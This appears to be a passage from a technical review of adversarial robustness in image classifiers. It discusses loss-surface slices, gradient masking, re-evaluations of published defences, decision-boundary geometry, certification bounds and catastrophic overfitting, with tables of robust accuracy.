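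| Training images | Loss in the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

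When the attack used cross-entropy, the network trained with ambiguous marks seemed to become more robust as the attack budget grew. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can turn a blank bubble into a filled one, so any measured accuracy above zero overstates the network's robustness. When the attack used the logit difference, which does not saturate, accuracy never rose as the budget grew.

The network trained only on clear bubbles had a gradient of exactly zero at the first PGD step on all 1,000 test images, yet it kept 99.5% accuracy at 16/255 under a working attack. Masked gradients are therefore evidence that an evaluation is unreliable, but they don't show that the model is weak.

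These networks had no defence, and Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to report masked gradients in such models. They diagnosed the masking by counting zero gradients and working through the arithmetic, without drawing a slice.

### Bumpy surfaces and longer attacks

Two re-evaluations in 2018 made loss plots familiar evidence against defences. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. It claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD with a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the earlier method of adversarial training. The attack was targeted, meaning it tried to produce a particular wrong label.

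Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, plotted the loss of a released model along the sign of its gradient and a random direction. The model's loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, with a dip close around the test image. A gradient attack makes slow progress on such a surface, which suggested running it for more steps. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably, and with up to 1,000 steps it fell to 0.6%. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%. The defence's creators accepted this result but said that their own figures came from other models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore refutes the robustness of the released model but does not test the original figures.

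Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2018) trained their own models, including two variants from the same proposal that need less computation. Clean logit pairing matches the logits of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. They plotted the loss surface along two random directions and found that all three methods could create many local maxima, where a gradient attack can get stuck. They then searched for the best step size and number of steps, and restarted PGD from random points up to 10,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limits were 76.5 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

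| Training method | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

For some images, PGD succeeded only from a good starting point, so a single run would have counted them as robust. On MNIST, the logit squeezing model still had 39.0% accuracy against PGD with one restart, even after the change to the step size and number of steps. Using more restarts removed most of that accuracy.

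Distortion in the plots was a correct sign of trouble for the two low-compute methods. It would have been a misleading reason to reject adversarial logit pairing on MNIST, which also had a distorted surface but kept 88.9% accuracy under attack. Mosbach and colleagues do not claim that all of this accuracy is real robustness, since the distortion might still have prevented their strongest attack from finding adversarial examples.

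### Smoothing the loss

If bumps in the surface make an attack fail, removing them should make it succeed. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* tests this on six defences. Each surface starts from a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image x and plots the loss at

x + ε₁·sgn(g₁) + ε₂·sgn(g₂)

where g₁ is the gradient, g₂ is an arbitrary direction perpendicular to it, and ε₁ and ε₂ each run from −8/255 to 8/255. At the corners, pixels for which the two signs agree or cancel in the right way change by 16/255, twice the attacker's budget. Only the diamond in the middle, half the plotted area, shows images that the attacker may use.

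All six surfaces were rugged. The smoothed attack replaces the loss at each point with its average over nearby points:

L_smooth(x) = E[L(x + η)], where η is Gaussian noise

Each PGD step averages the gradient over 16 noisy copies of the current image. The bumps remain if the noise is too weak, and the copies are too far away to be informative if it is too strong. The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

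| Defence | What it adds to the network | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric Noise Injection | Random noise in its layers | 49.4% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | Noise with learned strengths | 56.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | Noise in the penultimate layer | 39.8% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Weight-Covariance Alignment | Correlated noise | 61.7% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
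| Anti-Adversaries | An extra layer before the network | 63.2% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Discontinuous units instead of ReLUs | 58.0% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

The last two defences contain no randomness, so their rugged surfaces cannot come from noise that changes between runs. Smoothing lowered their accuracy by more than 17 points. For Learn2Perturb and SE-SNN, running PGD for longer caused most of the drop in accuracy, and smoothing the longer attack lowered it by only another 2.3 and 1.4 points. An attacker could not have known from the surfaces alone which remedy to try first.

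Smoothing averages gradients over neighbouring images, while EoT averages them over random versions of the network at a single image. Against ten steps of PGD, Parametric Noise Injection had 50.6% accuracy when the attack used neither technique, 49.1% with EoT, 48.7% with smoothing and 34.8% with both. Neither technique alone matched the combination, even with 32 samples.

For comparison, the paper plots nine high-scoring models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and their surfaces are smooth. It does not report how well the smoothed attack works on those models. That result would show whether smoothing helps specifically against rugged surfaces or strengthens PGD in general.

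### Standard and adapted attacks

AutoAttack, a widely used package by Croce and Hein, provides a check that doesn't require interpreting a plot. It runs several attacks that need no manual tuning, including APGD and a search that uses no gradients. One of its losses divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the loss, which guards against saturation. Mahmood and colleagues had to drop the division because their ballot networks had only two logits. If a loss slice is flat and AutoAttack finds many more adversarial examples than plain PGD, the plateau was probably hindering PGD.

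A high score under AutoAttack is weaker evidence, because AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that surviving a fixed set of attacks is necessary but not sufficient, and that an evaluation must also include adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs around the details of the defence.

The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and classifies the features at several layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines the layers' scores by taking the third-highest adjusted score for each class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that AutoAttack left the defence with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Its gradients also made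 visual sense. An unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features, which many researchers would take as a sign of real robustness.

The randomized model's loss surface, plotted along an adversarial direction and a random perpendicular one, was full of spikes. When Zhang and colleagues held the noise fixed, the surface became much smoother, although a large local minimum remained. Averaging over many noise draws gave a steadier shape with small spikes. The three plots showed that most of the spikes came from randomness, which is a reason to use expectation over transformation (EoT).

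The adaptive attack needed more than that. Zhang and colleagues suspected CrossMax of masking gradients, so they replaced it with a plain average, attacked the altered model and tried the resulting images on the real defence. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 8/255, accuracy changed as follows:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
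| With images transferred from the averaged model | 32.6% |
| With EoT added | 27.5% |
| With more steps, more random draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

Taking the better of this attack and a similar one based on APGD left 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These results justify the doubt that the plots raised about AutoAttack's figures. But the largest single drop in accuracy came from removing CrossMax, whereas the most conspicuous feature of the plots was the randomness. This comparison is only rough, because the order in which the researchers added the techniques affects how much each seems to contribute.

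They also tested the original attack directly. They retrained the network's last layer so that every test image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack on the altered network. An adequate attack should find all these examples, but the original passed only 60% of the tests.

Adaptive attacks can also contain errors. In the first version of this re-evaluation, each stage of the attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, which allowed changes up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the error. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

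Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, used several of these checks on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compressor, Hyperprior, seemed almost immune to attack. A ResNet-50 behind it had 78.73% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 78.84% under PGD with a budget of 4/255. When they replaced the gradients through the compressor with random numbers, PGD did about as badly as before, so the real gradients evidently carried no useful information. They then used a form of BPDA, in which they trained another network to imitate the compressor and attacked using that network's gradients. Accuracy fell to 0.98%.

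They drew loss surfaces for a different compressor, CRDR, which has adjustable realism. At high realism, it fills in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, that compression has removed. The standard deviation of the loss across the surface was 0.0544 for the classifier alone, 0.3343 with CRDR at low realism and 0.3156 at high realism. By this measure, the surfaces at the two settings were about equally rough. Under 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, however, accuracy was 7.68% at low realism and 19.22% at high realism.

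Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes the defence harder to attack and that gradient masking does not explain the difference. The standard deviation is weak evidence for this, because the loss also varies widely along a smooth, steep slope. Their attacks are better evidence. At both settings, attacks at 4/255 were stronger with CRDR's own gradients than with an imitation network's, the reverse of what happened with Hyperprior. Adding steps also had less and less effect, with accuracy at high realism falling from 36.10% with 10 steps to 20.84% with 100 and 19.22% with 400. Running the same attack for longer would therefore probably change little, though a differently designed attack might do better.

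## The case that one direction says too little

A CIFAR-10 image can change in 3,072 independent directions, and a slice follows only one direction, so the distance at which it crosses the decision boundary is only an upper limit on the robust radius. A slice also does not show how much of the surrounding space the model misclassifies. An image with a single direction that leads to an error can produce the same curve as an image with hundreds. Paiton and colleagues object that studies of one or two dimensions at a time do not establish how many independent directions lead to a nearby boundary, or how the boundary is shaped between them.

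### Church-window plots

The simplest remedy is a second axis. To draw a church-window plot, a researcher takes an attack direction d₁ of unit length and a second direction v, removes the part of v that runs along d₁, and rescales the rest to unit length:

d₂ = (v − (v·d₁)d₁) / ‖v − (v·d₁)d₁‖

The researcher then colours each point x + a·d₁ + b·d₂ by the class the model predicts there, which produces a map of coloured regions. Warde-Farley and Goodfellow drew such maps in a 2016 book chapter, *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*. A slice along the attack direction is one line through the centre of the map.

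The picture depends heavily on the choice of plane. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) maps several planes through the same CIFAR-10 test image. When the plane includes an error that PGD found at an ℓ2 distance of 0.12, the boundary runs close to the image. When two errors from random noise define the plane instead, the boundary does not appear to come close. The model is the same in both maps, but the second plane misses the direction in which the boundary is near.

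A map that includes an attack direction can miss closer errors too. Ford and colleagues plotted an error that PGD found at distance 0.189 from a photograph of a panda. A different attack found one at 0.024, about eight times closer, which does not appear on the map.

Comparing maps of different images requires a common scale. If each map's unit is the distance to its own image's adversarial example, an image with an adversarial example at distance 0.1 can produce the same map as one with its adversarial example at distance 1, although the second needs a perturbation ten times as large. Ford and colleagues draw a circle on their maps at the typical distance of a noisy image and give its radius, which is 2.22 for a CIFAR-10 image and 31.4 for the panda. A reader who assumed the two circles had the same radius would misjudge distances by a factor of 14.

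Adding axes soon becomes impossible. A map with 50 points per axis takes 2,500 model runs in two dimensions, 125,000 in three and about 10^17 in ten. Researchers who want to study more than two directions therefore sample distances to the decision boundary instead of drawing the whole region.

### Boundary distances in a thousand directions

Region classification is a defence that picks 100 random points in a small cube centred on the input and returns the class the network predicts most often for them. An attack that looks for the smallest change to the input stops just past the decision boundary, so the network still classifies most points around its adversarial examples correctly.

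He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, designed an attack called OPTMARGIN to get round this defence. The attacker picks 19 perpendicular shifts v₁ to v₁₉ of equal length, adds v₂₀ = 0, and searches for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c·Σ max(0, g(x′ + v_i))

where g is the margin and c balances the two terms. The sum is above zero as long as the network still classifies any of the 20 shifted copies correctly. The search therefore pushes x′ far enough into the wrong region for small shifts not to undo the attack.

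On 100 MNIST images, region classification correctly labeled 99% of unaltered images and 95% of examples from a minimal attack, but only 1% of OPTMARGIN examples. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 93%, 71% and 5%. The changes to the MNIST digits were visible, but the original digits were still clear.

He and colleagues then looked further out, moving away from each image in steps until the prediction changed, and recorded the distance and the new class. On MNIST, they used 784 perpendicular directions, as many as there are pixels, and went both ways along each, which gave 1,568 measurements per image. On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 directions.

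On MNIST, no threshold on a single distance, whether the smallest or the median, accurately separated OPTMARGIN examples from unaltered images. A small neural network did much better when given the full sorted list of distances and how often the directions led to the most common neighbouring classes. It wrongly flagged 9.6% of unaltered images and missed 7.2% of OPTMARGIN examples. He et al. report this as 90.4% accuracy, which is the rate for unaltered images, the harder of the two groups.

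This detector has to be trained on the attack it is meant to detect. When He and colleagues trained it on examples from the minimal attack instead, it missed 74.1% of OPTMARGIN examples on MNIST. They caution that they tested only a few attacks, and that a more sophisticated one might produce adversarial examples whose surroundings look like those of ordinary images. The 90.4% result is therefore evidence that the surroundings contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the detector would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

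Sampling even a thousand random directions can also give the wrong ranking of two models if none of those directions is one an attacker would choose. Adversarial training with PGD raised the MNIST network's accuracy under FGSM from 9% to 94%, but it brought the decision boundary closer to unaltered images in random directions. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training moved the boundary further away in random directions.

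### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

The shape of the boundary helps to explain why random directions reveal so little. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, found the nearest boundary point to each and measured how the boundary curves there. For a direction v along the boundary, the curvature is

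κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖²·‖∇F‖)

where F is the difference between the logits of the two classes and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. A flat boundary has zero curvature. In the two networks they tested, curvature was close to zero in most directions and substantial in only a few, and many images shared the same curved directions.

They then extracted 200 shared curved directions from 100 training images. Noise confined to these directions changed a network's predictions much more often than equally strong noise outside them. Adversarial perturbations also aligned with these directions more than random noise did. The part of a perturbation within them had on average 64% of its total length for one network and 60% for the other, compared with 25% for random noise. But the parts inside and outside add up in squared length, and 64% of the length is only 41% of the squared length, so most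 of the typical attack still lay outside the shared directions. These directions therefore show where vulnerability is concentrated, but they can't replace a search around the individual image.

A straight line can also make a connected class region look disconnected. In one ImageNet example, the line between two photographs with the same predicted class passed through four other classes, which suggests that the class occupies two separate regions. Fawzi and colleagues looked for a path that stayed within the class by taking the midpoint, moving it to the nearest image of the right class and repeating the procedure on each half. They tried this on 1,000 pairs in each of three settings, one of which paired a photograph with an adversarial example. The results suggested that a path within the class always exists, and the paths were on average 0.01% longer than the straight line. They checked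 closely spaced points along the paths, so they could have missed a very thin strip of another class.

Paiton and colleagues tested two earlier curvature formulas from this line of research on spheres, whose curvature is one divided by the radius, and found errors in both. They say the published measurements may still be right for the networks studied. Their own formula gave broadly similar results. Boundaries curved more in adversarial directions than in random ones, and those of ordinarily trained networks tended to bend away from the image, as Fawzi and colleagues had found.

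### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perpendicular directions lead from one image to an adversarial example. They started from the gradient. If the loss were linear, a change r would raise it by r·∇L. Suppose that the network fails once the loss has risen by γ, and that the attacker may make changes of ℓ2 length ε. Each successful direction must then have a cosine of at least γ/(ε‖∇L‖) with the gradient. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than one, so the largest possible number of successful directions is

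k = (ε‖∇L‖/γ)²

rounded down, and never more than the number of inputs. In a linear model, γ/‖∇L‖ is the crossing distance along the gradient. A budget of five times that distance therefore gives the attacker 25 perpendicular directions.

They built these sets of directions for MNIST networks with a budget of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel, and tested whether each direction fooled the network. Fully connected networks, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer, had an average of 44.28 successful directions per image, and the most vulnerable images had more than 200. An average of 24.87 also fooled a second network. Random combinations of the directions, at the same length, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time, so the space between the directions was adversarial too. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, had an average of 15.18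 successful directions, of which only 2.24 also fooled a second network.

In a linear model, the formula gives the number of directions from the budget and the crossing distance along the gradient. A single slice already shows that distance, so the count adds little to it. The experiments add evidence that real networks behave enough like the linear model for many of the predicted directions to work.

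Clipping makes the exact numbers doubtful. Tramèr and colleagues, like He and colleagues, clipped out-of-range pixels to the nearest allowed value before testing the altered images. Paiton and colleagues recomputed the angles for 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of directions from either method remained exactly perpendicular. Most of an MNIST image is black, and clipping removes any change that would make a black pixel darker. On an entirely black image, two random Gaussian changes that start at right angles would end up about 71° apart. Some of the 44 directions therefore overlap, and fewer than 44 may be independent.

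### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues avoid this problem by building the pixel limits into the search. For each image, they look for a series of changes δ₁, δ₂ and so on, each of which minimises

1/L(x + δ_m) + κ·‖δ_m‖

where L is the cross-entropy loss and κ sets the penalty for length. The altered image must be misclassified, its pixels must stay in range, and δ_m must be perpendicular to every earlier change. The first change leads to the nearest boundary that the search can find. The second leads to the nearest one at right angles to the first, and the series continues in the same way. The search is greedy, meaning that it never goes back to revise an earlier choice.

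The search found 50 directions for each of the 100 CIFAR-10 test images, and the researchers stopped there because of the computation required. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks for an allowed change of a given ℓ2 length along the first or the tenth direction. On unchanged images, accuracy was 95.25% after ordinary training and 90.83% after adversarial training.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
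|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

A change of length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions was enough to fool the ordinary network on every image. A defence that blocked the nearest direction would leave at least nine others that need a change of similar length, and a slice along the nearest direction does not show them.

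To see what happens between these directions, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions in the space spanned by the first n of them. The boundary distance rose slowly, less than in proportion to n, and most of the increase came in the first few dimensions. The distance usually changed smoothly from one direction to another, but in a minority of cases the boundary was much further away between two adversarial directions than along either of them. Repeating the sample ten times for one image changed the mean distance by less than 1%, so sampling noise is not a serious concern.

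Adversarial training moved the boundary outwards in every direction measured. Judging by the table, the adversarially trained network needed changes roughly eight times as large to do as badly as the ordinary one, in the tenth direction as well as the first. A slice along the direction in which the boundary is nearest would therefore have ranked these two networks correctly. This supports using slices, provided the researcher can find that direction, which took a dedicated search here.

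Adversarial training also flattened the boundary and changed which wrong classes lay nearby. For eight of the ten classes, the 50 directions led to a more even mix of wrong labels than before. This effect was weaker in the larger WideResNet-70. Network design affected boundary distances much less than the training method did.

The measured distances are upper bounds, so they may be too large, and an early mistake in the greedy search affects every later direction. The averages also omit crossings outside the pixel range, which make up as much as 60% of the sample for the ordinary network. Distant crossings are more likely to fall outside the range, so omitting them probably makes the averages too small. The fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available.

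The MNIST results give less support to the idea of a broad vulnerable region. At a length of 2, the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy was 1.77% in the first direction, 47.91% in the third and 93.55% in the tenth. For more than 95% of the images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Paiton and colleagues consider the MNIST results largely consistent with those for CIFAR-10 and suggest that the search was harder because MNIST pixels lie so close to their limits. Whatever the cause, an attacker who has to produce valid images has far fewer good directions on MNIST, which is also the dataset used for the original slice.

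### What broad regions imply for the linear explanation

Some of this evidence supports the explanatory view. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy inferred from a slice that adversarial examples occupy contiguous regions of space, not the isolated pockets proposed earlier. The measurements in many directions support that inference, as Paiton and colleagues themselves conclude. Ford and colleagues add that on their two main maps the PGD error and the noise error lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge, much like one a linear model would produce.

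*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* offers a measure of how broad these regions are. The method starts from random noise images and takes gradient steps until a network assigns each of them to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. It then computes how many dimensions the resulting images occupy:

d = (Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j²

where λ_j is the variance of the images along the jth of a set of perpendicular axes. If the variance is equal along every axis, d is the full number of dimensions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, those with lower values of d had higher robust accuracy.

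The starting noise already varies in almost every dimension, so the value of 3,060 partly reflects where the search began. A test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, also suggests this, because d was as high for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom". Still, the result means that a network can become confident about a class without the images converging on a common pattern. A slice that enters a high-confidence region at one point does not show how broad the region is.

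Broad regions alone do not confirm that networks are vulnerable because they are linear, but *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) provides evidence for this explanation. It restricted PGD to randomly chosen subspaces and found that the success rate closely followed a rule derived from a linear two-class model. Under an ℓ2 budget, the rule implies that an attacker limited to a random quarter of the dimensions needs twice the budget.

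The 50 directions that Paiton and colleagues found for every CIFAR-10 image are harder to reconcile with a linear model. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine independent differences between its logits. Once a perfect greedy search has used up the nine directions that affect these differences, no change perpendicular to them can alter the prediction, ignoring the pixel limits. Finding 50 therefore suggests that either the boundary curves around the image, or the early directions were so imprecise that they left much of the gradient for later ones. The curvature measurements favour the first explanation, but the distances are only upper bounds, so they don't rule out the second.

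The two results are compatible if the boundary is flat in most directions and curved in a few. A random subspace consists mostly of flat directions, so a linear rule works well there, but an adversarial search finds the curved ones. The linear explanation may therefore predict how networks respond to attacks in random subspaces without describing the region a determined attacker would explore.

### One image is a sample of one

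Plotting more directions for one image does not show how the network behaves on other images. In the table above, a change of length 0.1 along the nearest direction fooled the ordinary network on 46 of the 100 images. A researcher who picked one of these images at random and plotted it up to that length would have been almost as likely to see a vulnerable network as a robust one. The number of adversarial directions that Tramèr and colleagues counted also varied widely between images.

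To compare this variation with the effect of retraining, Paiton and colleagues trained each of their MNIST networks five times from different random starting weights and measured the distances again. The distances for any one image varied less across the five networks than the distances for different images varied within one network. A researcher with limited computing time would therefore learn more from measuring additional images than from retraining the model and plotting the same image again.

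## Does the crossing point tell how far away the boundary is?

A crossing point gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, because the robust radius r is the smallest crossing distance over all directions:

r ≤ t*(d) for every direction d

A crossing at t = 0.3 proves that the model is vulnerable at that distance, provided the image there is valid. Anyone can confirm this by running the model on an image just past the crossing. Even if the slice has no crossing before t = 0.3, the boundary could still be 0.01 away in another direction.

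A single crossing gives an upper bound on the radius in more than one norm. Suppose an FGSM slice through a CIFAR-10 image crosses the boundary when every pixel value has changed by 2/255. The radius is then at most about 0.008 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.43 in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 bound may be much looser, because the FGSM direction is suited to the ℓ∞ norm and a different direction could reach the boundary at a smaller ℓ2 distance.

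### Bounds from below

A lower bound on the radius has to rule out errors in every direction at once. Certification methods calculate a distance c within which no change to the image can alter the prediction. Together with a slice, this gives

c ≤ r ≤ t*(d)

The simplest certificate uses an upper limit K on how fast the margin can change per unit of distance anywhere near the image. If the margin starts at g(0), the distance to a point where it reaches zero is at least g(0)/K, so c = g(0)/K. We can't determine K from a slice, because the margin may fall faster in directions off the line.

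Another method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of values that each unit of a network could take. Consider a network with two inputs, both zero at the start, and the margin

g = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If each input may change by up to ε, neither ReLU can output more than 2ε. The interval method assumes both can reach 2ε at once, so it guarantees a margin of at least 1 − 4ε. This is positive for ε below 0.25, so the certified distance is c = 0.25. But the ReLUs need opposite values of x₂ to reach 2ε, with x₂ = ε for the first and x₂ = −ε for the second. Their sum never exceeds 2ε, so the true radius is 0.5. A slice that changes x₂ alone crosses the boundary at t = 1. From the certificate and the slice alone, we can place the radius between 0.25 and 1, but we can't tell whether a better certificate or a better direction would narrow that range more.

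Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, mention interval bound propagation, linear relaxations and randomized smoothing as ways to prove robustness, but judge them computationally inefficient and less effective than adversarial training. Randomized smoothing also certifies a different classifier, which returns the original classifier's most likely prediction when random noise is added to the image. To compare its certificate with a crossing distance, a researcher has to draw the slice through the smoothed classifier.

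### Attack directions and random directions

In a linear model, the gap between the radius and a crossing distance depends only on the angle of the slice. Let w list how much the margin changes with each pixel value, and let θ be the angle between w and the direction d. If the slice runs both ways from the image, it crosses the boundary at

t*(d) = g(0) / (‖w‖₂·|cos θ|)

In the earlier linear example, with a margin of 2 and ‖w‖₂ = 4, the radius was 0.5 and a slice at 60° to the steepest direction crossed the boundary at 1. Along a random direction, the crossing is typically much farther away. In 3,072 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between a random direction and w is 1/√3072, or about 0.018, which puts the crossing at about 28.

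The crossing distance varies widely around this figure from one random direction to another. The median is about 41, and 90% of directions cross between roughly 14 and 440. The mean is infinite, because directions almost perpendicular to w cross arbitrarily far away. The average over a sample of random directions therefore depends heavily on the few longest distances.

Most of these crossings also lie outside the valid range of pixel values. Even for a uniform mid-grey image, moving along a random line typically pushes some pixel past black or white at a distance of about 7.5.

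Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned this comparison into a general rule. They chose a random subspace of m dimensions and looked for the shortest change within it that altered the prediction. With m = 1, this is a slice along a random line, searched in both directions. For a linear classifier with n inputs, the shortest change is about √(n/m) times the radius, so an attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change about ten times the radius.

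In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi and colleagues (2018) derived the same √n scaling under both kinds of noise for linear classifiers with random weights. They report that their predictions were accurate for deep networks.

Fawzi and colleagues tested their rule on four networks, using subspaces with 1% to 100% of the dimensions. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The largest discrepancy came from a small CIFAR-10 network with a 1% subspace. That subspace still has about 31 dimensions, so these measurements don't test the rule for a single line.

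Their theorem also gives little information about a single line. For the linear example above, with two classes, it places the crossing between about 9 and 914 with a probability of at least 90%. For a curved boundary, the theorem also limits how sharply the boundary may bend. For one random line in 3,072 dimensions and a probability of 80%, the boundary may curve no more than a sphere whose radius is about 17 million times the distance to the boundary. The rule may still hold for boundaries that curve more, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

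A researcher therefore can't recover the radius by dividing the crossing distance of a random slice by √n. An attack direction gives a much tighter upper bound on the radius, although how tight depends on the attack.

### Several crossings on one line

So far, t* has meant the first crossing on the line, but a measurement may return a later one. Suppose that on a line from 0 to 1, the model is right up to 0.2, wrong from there to 0.3, right again until 0.8 and wrong after that. Binary search tests 0.5 first, finds a correct prediction and discards everything below that point, including the errors between 0.2 and 0.3. It then converges on 0.8, which is four times the distance to the first crossing.

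The result is still a valid upper limit on the radius, because the model does fail just beyond 0.8, but it is the wrong value for t*(d). If the line had stopped at 0.7, the model would have been correct at both ends and the search could not have started. A researcher who checked only the two ends would have recorded no crossing.

Scanning the line first helps, but the points have to be close enough together. A grid of 21 points from 0 to 8/255 has a spacing of 0.4/255. If an error interval is 0.2/255 wide and equally likely to lie anywhere, the grid misses it half the time. An interval of width a falls between points spaced h apart with probability 1 − a/h, as long as a is smaller than h. Using 41 points would halve the spacing and guarantee that at least one point lands in the interval. Exact computation along the line, which is possible for ReLU networks, avoids the problem.

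Whether such a narrow error matters depends on what the attacker can submit. An attacker restricted to ordinary image files could use the error only if it contained a whole step of 1/255, while one who can feed unrounded numbers to the model could use it even if it didn't.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Some training methods produce repeated crossings across much of a dataset. Fast adversarial training saves time by training on examples made with a single gradient step instead of a full PGD attack. It can work well for many epochs and then suddenly fail. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, rises.

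Kim and colleagues found the reason by plotting the loss of a CIFAR-10 network along the FGSM direction and a random one. The network classified the image correctly at the full step of 8/255 but misclassified it at smaller steps along the same line. PGD takes small steps and can stop in this region, whereas FGSM skips over it. They plotted the first four images from each of the training and test sets, rather than picking images with striking curves.

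To measure how common the problem was, they took the images the network classified correctly both without perturbation and at the full FGSM step. They tested 100 points on the line between and defined distortion as the share of these images with an error at any point. In one training run, distortion first rose at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD fell. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, while the network recovered, and then returned permanently. Networks trained with multi-step attacks had no distortion at any stage of training.

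The remedy supports the view that these errors cause the collapse, which the timing alone doesn't show. For each training image, Kim and colleagues tested two to four evenly spaced points on the line and trained on the nearest one that the network misclassified. If it misclassified none, they used the full step. This prevented the collapse over 200 epochs. As a control, they gave every image the same step size, equal to their method's average at that epoch. Training still collapsed, so the benefit came from checking each image's own line, not from smaller steps in general.

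The table shows results on the CIFAR-10 test set with a budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 hours |
| With three points checked per line | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 hours |
| PGD with 7 steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 hours |

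The first network was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. When Kim and colleagues attacked only images that it already classified correctly, its FGSM accuracy was 84.4%. The other 10.7 points therefore came from images that it got wrong until FGSM altered them.

The network trained with checks along the attack direction was less robust than the one trained with PGD. It had no distortion on its training images and resisted a seven-step PGD attack on nearly all of them, but the 50-step attack succeeded on two thirds of test images. Some of that gap comes from testing on new images with a stronger attack. The inequality r ≤ t*(d) also allows such a gap, since removing the errors along one line leaves those in other directions.

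*SORA* shows the same pattern across a whole test set by measuring FGSM accuracy at a range of step sizes. The table compares two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with FGSM and one with ten-step PGD.

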